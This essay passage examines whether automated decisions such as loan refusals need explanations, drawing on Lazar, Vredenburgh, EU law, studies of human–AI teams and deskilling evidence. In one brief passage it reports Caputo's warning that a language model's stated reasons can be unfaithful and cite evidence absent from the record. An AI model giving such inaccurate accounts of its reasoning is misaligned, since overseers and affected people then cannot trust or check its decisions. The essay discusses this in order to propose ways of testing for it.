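The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the power that automated decisions give to the people who control them. In Lazar's account, people have power over others when they can shape those others' prospects, options and attitudes but the others can't do the same to them. Good ends aren't normally enough to make using power permissible. The people who hold it must also use it in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to use it, which he calls authority.

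Lazar argues that both standards depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those in power meet them. If a government treats like cases alike and stays within its mandate, but does so in secret, its citizens can't tell whether it is treating them as equals. Lazar thinks they therefore do not enjoy equal standing, because social relations consist partly in how people understand those relations.

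Authority has a similar requirement. Suppose a town appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Neither she nor anyone else can prove that the town appointed her. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give her authority over you.

On this view, decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, but also to the individuals whose freedom they restrict. They don't have to explain each decision as it happens, but they must be able to do so on request, and it may be enough to explain how the whole system works. If publishing an explanation would help people game the system, or help an enemy in wartime, they can give it in confidence to the public's representatives.

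The public would need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers trained it on, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions. The public would also need to know who made the design choices and on whose authority. Much of this information is about the institution rather than the network, so a government can provide it even if nobody can say what each parameter does.

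Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, as London argues about medicine. He replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can measure accuracy in trials, and patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests largely match their own. A lender's interests often differ from an applicant's, and the lender usually doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lazar also replies that people have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator simply because he is a dictator. That won't persuade someone who judges governments only by their results, but few people seem to judge them that way.

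Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, distinguish fairness, which is about how people use power, from legitimacy, which is about whether they should have it at all. When American courts began using COMPAS, the company that built it gained influence over whom judges detain before trial. Showing that COMPAS is accurate or treats groups fairly wouldn't show that the company should have that influence.

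Lazar's argument may help a refused borrower less than Vredenburgh's. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from companies that only operate with the public's permission. An ordinary bank probably belongs to the second group. Companies in that group must still show that they have permission, but the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to them. So his argument is strongest for welfare offices, courts and large platforms, and a borrower would do better to appeal to her own interest in being able to plan.

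### Refused at an income of 30,000

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant whose income it recorded as £30,000, and tells her that £34,000 would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have led to a different result. It is short, and with it she can wait for a promotion, look for a less demanding lender, or notice that the bank used last year's salary when she now earns £35,000.

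To see what it leaves out, suppose the bank uses a simple formula:

score = income − ½ × debt

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by subtracting half their debt from their income, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30,000. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000 scores 26,000, so the bank turns her down and tells her that an income of £34,000 would have got her the loan. This is true, but the bank left out a more useful option, which is that she could also have qualified by paying off her debt. That might be much easier for her than getting a 13% raise.

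She also can't tell from the statement whether the rule is fair. Suppose the bank requires a score of 30,000 in her postcode and only 26,000 everywhere else. A man across the road, in the next postcode, has the same income and debt and gets the loan. What the bank told her is still true. She would discover the difference only if she learned the rule or compared her case with his.

Counterfactuals can also reveal unequal treatment. For example, someone can change only a person's race to see whether COMPAS gives a different score. Lazar recommends such comparisons but warns that they won't deal with every kind of structural discrimination. Testing pairs of applicants from different postcodes would quickly expose this bank's rule, but someone has to think of testing postcodes.

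The applicant might know the whole formula and still not know whether it was fair. The bank might justify using her postcode by saying that people there default more often. She could reply that she shouldn't be judged by her neighbours' defaults, or that the figures are out of date. They can have this argument only if the bank gives its reasons for the rule. Vredenburgh's normative explanations are meant to provide those reasons.

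The statement also doesn't guarantee a future loan, because £34,000 may no longer be enough if the bank retrains its system next month. Applicants may also raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. If the system favoured people with several bank accounts, applicants would learn to open more accounts without improving their finances. Vredenburgh therefore wants causal explanations to cover what leads people to repay their loans, and explicitly distinguishes her proposal from counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs.

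### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers disagree about whether this is a right to explanation. The EU Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough.

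The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in the data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

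Telling our applicant about the £34,000 might therefore largely satisfy the court, although it wouldn't show whether the rule is fair. The judgment requires a company to explain how it used a person's data, but not why its rule is a good one. The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a merely plausible story isn't enough.

The right in that case applies to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court had ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the right simply by having an employee pass on a score. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* lists related protections, including a right to be told about automated decision-making and rules on human intervention.

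The AI Act addresses the problem through the organisations that use a system, which it calls deployers. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. The Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

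Like Zednik's bank clerk, a loan officer can interpret an applicant's score without knowing why she received it. If he also knows which applicants the developers tested the system on and how often it is wrong, he can decide when to distrust its scores, but he still can't tell her much about why she received hers.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Article 86 can be more useful than the GDPR when a human makes the final decision, because the GDPR may not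 cover such cases.

Parts of this are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those duties include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which is among the Act's remedies and had an original date of 2 August 2026. Even if Article 86 binds banks before the end of 2027, they may have little to tell an applicant until developers have to give them the information that Article 13 requires.

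*What goes into an explanation?*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists six kinds of explanation. One is the rationale for the decision, which would include the £34,000 figure. The others cover who is responsible and whom to contact for a human review, what data the system used, what its designers did to make it fair, how they made it safe and accurate, and what impact it has. An applicant who received all six would be in a much better position to object than one who received only the figure.

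### Whether AI systems should explain more than people do

A human loan officer's explanation for refusing the applicant might also have been inaccurate. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that human decisions are opaque too. They think it is a double standard to demand a detailed account of an algorithm's inner workings when we ask people only for their reasons. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right, and described two kinds of situations in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

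One reason to be stricter with algorithms is scale. A loan officer with an odd prejudice affects only the applicants he sees, and they can try another branch, whereas a system used by the whole bank affects everyone who applies. Lazar notes that the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS can influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions, which no individual could previously do outside the proper legislative and judicial processes. Another reason is that we have much less experience of how neural networks go wrong than of how loan officers do. Vredenburgh thinks that explanations take fewer resources to produce for algorithms than for people, and that the requirements for algorithms should therefore be at least as strict.

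Lazar rejects the idea that human decisions in institutions are hopelessly opaque. An official can say what procedure she followed, what evidence she used and whether she treated similar cases in the same way, and others can check her answers without reading her mind. He thinks AI systems could meet the same demands. Applying these demands to both seems the best way to settle much of the dispute, though meeting them can take far more work for an algorithm. A loan officer who has read a five-page file can say what was in it, but a developer whose network uses thousands of inputs may need a series of experiments to find out which ones mattered.

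Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI systems may eventually be easier to examine than officials. When an official denies a disability claim, nobody can verify that her written reasons are her real ones, and she may not know herself. Psychologists have found that people often misreport what influenced their judgements. Courts therefore ask agencies for written records, and experienced officials learn to write records that survive review whatever their real reasons were. Neural networks, by contrast, are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". Caputo suggests that a reviewer might one day find internal activity that indicates a pretext, or confirm that a system considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed.

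He admits that current techniques provide only limited insight into large models. But people can already run the same case through a network again with one fact changed. They can't do this with an official, because an official who reviews the file a second time remembers the first review.

The reasons a language model gives can be unfaithful too, and Caputo warns that they may cite evidence that isn't in the file. He suggests checking each citation against the record and testing whether the factors a model names change its decisions in similar cases. If such tests become reliable, stricter demands on algorithms will be easier to defend, because it is reasonable to ask for a better explanation where one is available.

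### Whether a justification is enough

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think the demand for explanations is mostly a mistake. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of acting. John, for example, thinks he may have a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

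On one view, explanations of black-box systems are supposed to give motivating reasons, the ones that actually led to a decision, but can't. Institutions should instead give people normative reasons, the ones that justify the decision. An appeal court similarly reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether something else secretly influenced her. On this view, people can trust a model that is reliable and makes justifiable decisions, even if nobody can explain it.

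In Babic and colleagues' main example, an AI system places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. Tom couldn't learn from an approximate model of the system whether he deserves a higher place. He needs to hear about considerations such as how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long each patient would probably live afterwards. He also needs to know that his race and religion made no difference. Babic and colleagues want people to do this moral reasoning rather than leave it to another program.

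This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that knowing how a system reached a decision would settle the moral question. If a bank could trace every step from a postcode to a refusal, it would still have to show that it should use postcodes. They are also right that giving reasons exposes those reasons to criticism. They think institutions should normally justify sensitive decisions and decisions about scarce resources, but need to justify many others only on request. A firm wouldn't have to justify each prediction its high-frequency trading system makes.

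Like Babic and colleagues, Vredenburgh wants institutions to give normative reasons, and she says that people don't usually need a decision-maker's motivating reasons to hold it to account. But she requires institutions' explanations to cite, at least approximately, the rules they use to make decisions. Babic and colleagues allow institutions to develop a justification after the decision, even if the considerations in it played no part in what the system did.

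A justification of that sort can leave a person with a serious complaint. Suppose a landlord turns a family away because of their religion, then discovers that they once fell behind on their rent. The arrears might have justified refusing them, but he still discriminated against them. A neural network has no such prejudice, but it may have learned to treat a postcode as a sign of something that should not affect the decision. If the bank can search her file after the fact for any reason to refuse her, it will often find one. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, so even their own analogy implies that the cause of a decision sometimes matters.

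One of their other examples seems to count against them. When a child throws a rock at a window, they say, a parent doesn't want to hear how the child's arm moved, but asks why he thought it was acceptable. This is a good reason not to demand a mechanical explanation, but it doesn't show that a justification is all people want. The parent is asking what the child was thinking, which sounds much more like a request for his motivating reasons than for whatever could be said in favour of throwing rocks.

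Whether a decision is justified can also depend on how it was made. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that queues 50 White patients ahead of 50 Black patients who are younger and healthier. They find this order hard to justify, but suggest that someone might try to defend it if it came from a fair lottery. A fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10^29 draws, so anyone who offered this defence would need excellent evidence that the lottery took place. That evidence would be an explanation of how the system made the queue.

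They could strengthen their proposal by requiring institutions to apply a justification consistently. They already object to a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and then switches to the poorest without saying so. If the bank says that a debt of £8,000 justified refusing the applicant, a regulator could check how many people with the same income and debt it accepted. If it accepted most of them, the debt can't be the whole reason. This test checks the justification against the network's decisions without requiring anyone to understand the network.

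It also matters more that the stated reasons are the real ones when the person can act on them. Tom can't change his age or his chance of surviving surgery, so good reasons for his place in the queue, applied to everyone in it, may be nearly all he could ask for. The applicant can change her finances, so if the bank cites her debt when its system responded to something else, she may spend a year paying it off, apply again and be refused again.

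## What dependence does to the people who rely on AI

A refused borrower may deal with a bank's system only once, but the woman with diabetes may follow her AI insulin adviser three times a day for decades, and a radiologist may read mammograms alongside a program until she retires. Even if nearly every output is good, years of reliance could leave the woman and the radiologist less able to notice the bad ones.

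### Believing things on other people's evidence

People relied on sources they couldn't check long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and in some cases he might never succeed. For example, he believes relativity theory is correct, but he couldn't master freshman calculus and cannot read the books that support the theory.

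Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson has good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. She needs grounds for thinking that the expert carried out the necessary inquiry, but she doesn't need to understand his reasons. If she did, most beliefs in an advanced culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who insisted on judging everything for herself would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

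He adds that a chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. But when an opaque AI system predicts that a patient's cancer will return, nobody has the reasons for that prediction. Her doctor relies on the people who tested the system, and they know only how often it is right.

This is a serious problem only if Hardwig is right that grounds for trusting a source are not evidence for what the source reports. He admits that others will disagree, and their view seems more natural. A falling barometer is evidence of rain even to someone who doesn't know how a barometer works. If their view is right, a well-tested system's prediction is evidence too, and depending on it isn't irrational just because nobody can give the reasons behind it.

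### Who answers for an opaque instrument

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists need to be able to trust one another, not just rely on their sources. She uses a common distinction between trust and reliance. A biologist whose colleague invents data can blame the colleague, while a climber whose rope breaks can only be disappointed in it. Scientists can't repeat all of each other's work, so they have to count on their colleagues to follow accepted procedures, record honestly what they did, and make acceptable value judgements, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real effects.

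An astronomer who doesn't understand her telescope's detector can trust the engineers who do, and they can answer for it. Koskinen thinks that nobody can fully answer for an opaque AI system, because not even its developers know how it reaches its results. She gives the example of a small, garish sticker that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. A classifier labels any photograph containing the sticker as a toaster, and it isn't entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if her classifier labeled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake, and she has no colleague who understands the classifier well enough to warn her.

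Koskinen's argument applies only to AI outputs that serve as the justification for a scientific claim, as when a classifier's labels become an astronomer's data. She agrees that opacity is harmless when AI only suggests an idea and scientists justify it by other means. Her argument therefore doesn't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or to the entanglement-swapping layout that a team in China built and tested.

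Defenders of AI-based science could reply that people's minds are opaque too. Koskinen answers that, whatever went on in their heads, scientists have to give public reasons that others can examine, and an opaque classifier may provide none. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that explanation methods can supply public reasons, that developers can be responsible for systems they don't fully understand, and that some uncertainty remains even in research done entirely by people. The point about developers seems stronger than the one about explanations, because explanations added afterwards are often wrong, while we already hold drug companies responsible for medicines whose workings they cannot explain.

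The best reply is probably that scientists can trust the people who test a system instead of people who understand it. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes this case with AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP competition give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold2 did extremely well in 2020. Nobody could say exactly how it arrived at each shape, but the organisers were responsible for the test, and biologists could hold them to account if they had leaked the solutions.

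This restores the chain of trust, but a tester can vouch for a detector only in cases like those tested, whereas an engineer who understands it can also say how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Institutions that certify AI systems therefore have to say what they tested, and users have to remember it. Lee (2026) warns in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit, and she thinks AI tools for evaluating research are particularly prone to this. A hospital would make the same mistake if it cited the Swedish breast-screening trial as grounds for letting the program clear women by itself.

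### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless and a well-tested system classifies it as cancer. She could set her own opinion aside, as Raz's pre-emption thesis would suggest if the system were an authority. The argument for doing so is that if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her own view can only lower her accuracy.

Lange rejects this. The system may lack information that the user has, but its record encourages her to assume that it has already considered everything. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, while a system may give no such sign. And if it offers no reasons, a doctor who drops her own has none left. Lange prefers to treat the output as one reason among others. He would have users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

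- The question lies outside the area in which developers validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has information that the system plausibly did not consider.

In any other case the user defers, so Lange's rule looks more like replacement with exceptions than weighing. The two approaches may also lead to the same decision more often than their defenders suggest. Suppose the dermatologist is right about 80% of moles and the system about 93%, and that their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 0.93 × 0.80 = 74.4% of cases and both wrong in 0.07 × 0.20 = 1.4%, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right about 77% of the time. If she has to decide at once and knows nothing else about the case, she should follow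 the system whether or not she weighs her own opinion.

Her opinion is still useful if she can order a biopsy. When she disagrees with the system, the chance that the system is wrong rises from 7% to 23%, which may be enough to justify a biopsy. She would miss this warning if she never formed her own opinion.

She can also do better than the system if she knows where it is weak. Suppose a tenth of her photographs come from a new camera, and the system is right on only 60% of those. It must then be right on nearly 97% of the rest. If she is right on 80% of both kinds, the results for 1,000 moles are as follows.

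| What she does | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always uses her own judgement | 800 |
| Always follows the system | 930 |
| Overrides it on photographs from the new camera | 950 |
| Overrides it on a random tenth of photographs | 917 |

With the same skill and number of overrides, the doctor can raise accuracy to 95% or lower it to 91.7%, depending on which cases she overrides. Each override gains 20 percentage points on average on a weak case and loses about 17 on any other. To avoid lowering accuracy, she therefore needs at least 45% of her overrides to fall on weak cases, although only 10% of all cases are weak. This assumes that the new camera doesn't make her less accurate. If its photographs are so blurred that she is right about only 60% of them, she gains nothing by overriding the system.

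In this example, knowing which cameras the system's developers tested helps her most. A good system could provide some of this kind of information itself. For example, AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein shape, so a biologist can see which parts to doubt.

Some philosophers would deny that the dermatologist is dealing with an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate they are. On this view, only a person who has properly made a system part of her own work can be an expert with it, and any duty to defer is to the person and the system together. Lange adopts a definition on which being in a better position to help someone reach the truth is enough. The disagreement is partly about definitions and doesn't change the figures in the table, but it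 matters to patients. On the stricter view, a patient has no reason to defer to a program's output passed on by a clinic that doesn't know when the program fails.

### How well people do with AI advice

Experiments suggest that people often misjudge when to override AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In a task that involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%. In another that involved classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

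These two cases fit the overall pattern, in which combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at telling when to ignore advice about it. Results varied a lot around the averages, though, and most of the experiments tested decisions. Combinations did better at creating things, such as text, but few experiments tested this.

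Later trials have also had mixed results. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on written cases with or without GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The Swedish breast-screening trial had a better result, but it didn't test the program alone, so it can't show that people and the program did better together than either would alone. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, so if the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, there are now more tasks in which people make the results worse by stepping in.

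People can also step in too rarely, and models that display their reasoning might encourage this. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that a chain of thought makes a system seem to deliberate, and therefore seem like something a person could hand over a judgement to. Whether she does so depends on whether she also thinks the system knows more than she does. They say that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference, but they still want to discourage developers from having models give users reasons for their outputs.

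Their paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment. They note that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but this is weak evidence about reasoning, because the summaries don't display any. Someone looking up a shop's closing time may also not need to check. Earlier research on explanations is more relevant. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's answer whether or not it was correct. To find out whether chains of thought have the same effect, researchers could show people identical answers with and without the reasoning and count how often they accept the wrong ones. If the reasoning helped people reject wrong answers, hiding it would be a mistake.

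### Losing the skill to check

The dermatologist's 80% accuracy could fall if she stopped practising. At 70%, she would gain only 10 percentage points by overriding the system on a weak case and lose about 27 by overriding it on any other. To break even, she would then need 73% of her overrides to fall on weak cases, up from 45%. At 60%, she could not improve on the system even if she recognised every weak case.

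There is some evidence that this kind of decline happens. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a program for spotting adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the program arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the program. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

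A fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use the program, so something else may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled between the two periods, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. And the study was too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered with a little practice. The result justifies a controlled trial, but it doesn't establish that AI made these doctors worse.

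Relying on AI may do more harm to people who have yet to learn a skill. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites two experiments with students that had different results. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did much better during practice, but on a later exam without help they did 17% worse than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In the other, by Kestin and colleagues, students learned more from a carefully structured AI tutor than from a class.

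In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. They think that handing mental work to AI can keep people from learning new skills and let existing ones decay, but that the risk depends on how people use AI. They also suggest that basic mental abilities might be more resilient than particular skills, so the dermatologist might forget how to read a mole without becoming worse at thinking in general.

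Lange expects his account to limit this decline, because users have to stay alert for the four situations in which they shouldn't defer. That may be optimistic. The Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves while the program marked suspicious spots on the screen, but if the study is right, their detection without it got worse. People probably need practice at the task itself. If the dermatologist judged one mole in twenty without the system, her overall accuracy would fall only from 93% to about 92.4%. She could avoid that loss by writing down her own diagnosis before looking at the system's, but this would take time, and a busy clinic might soon stop doing it.

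### What chess players kept

The larger worry is that such losses accumulate across a whole society. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes a 2026 editorial in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. They warn that AI is advancing fast enough to outpace people's understanding of it, even as AI systems get better at modelling people, and that the time left to understand AI is shrinking.

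*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how reliance on AI could widen the gap. If a system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution may sensibly hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Its output rises at first. But doctoral students become the next generation of experts, so decades later few people would know enough to notice the system's mistakes, an outcome no single institution would have chosen. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) adds that reliability makes the problem worse, because people have less reason to understand something when they can look up a correct answer.

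Chess seems to show that this need not happen. Engines have been stronger than any person for about two decades, yet people still play, and top players are widely thought to have become stronger by preparing with engines they can't fully follow. Ratings can't show how much stronger, because they only compare players with one another. The board game Go provides better evidence. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of their moves improved markedly after a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The players also tried more new moves, so they were not only memorising the program's.

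But chess and Go players have unusually good reasons to keep their skills. Tournaments ban engines during play, so a grandmaster who lets an engine do her thinking at home will lose games. Correspondence chess generally allows engines, and nearly all games between top players now end in draws, with little that a person can easily add. Most workplaces are more like correspondence chess. A hospital has no reason to ban a program that supplies correct diagnoses. Chess players also find out quickly whether an idea works, whereas a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer. The games are therefore good evidence that people can learn from systems they don't fully understand, but weak evidence that they will do so when nothing requires them to work without them.

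Chess also can't show whether people would remain able to revise their goals, because its aim is always checkmate. Zhu and colleagues argue that understanding would still matter even if AI could produce and verify results better than people, because people would still have to decide what they want, and they decide better when they understand the alternatives.

The woman with diabetes may face this problem even if her adviser never makes a mistake. Suppose it keeps her blood sugar within a range that she and her doctor chose ten years ago. If she no longer remembers how food, exercise and insulin affect one another, she may not realise that a slightly wider range would free her from much of the routine she dislikes. She would need to know a fair amount about diabetes to discover this, though nothing about how the network calculates her doses.
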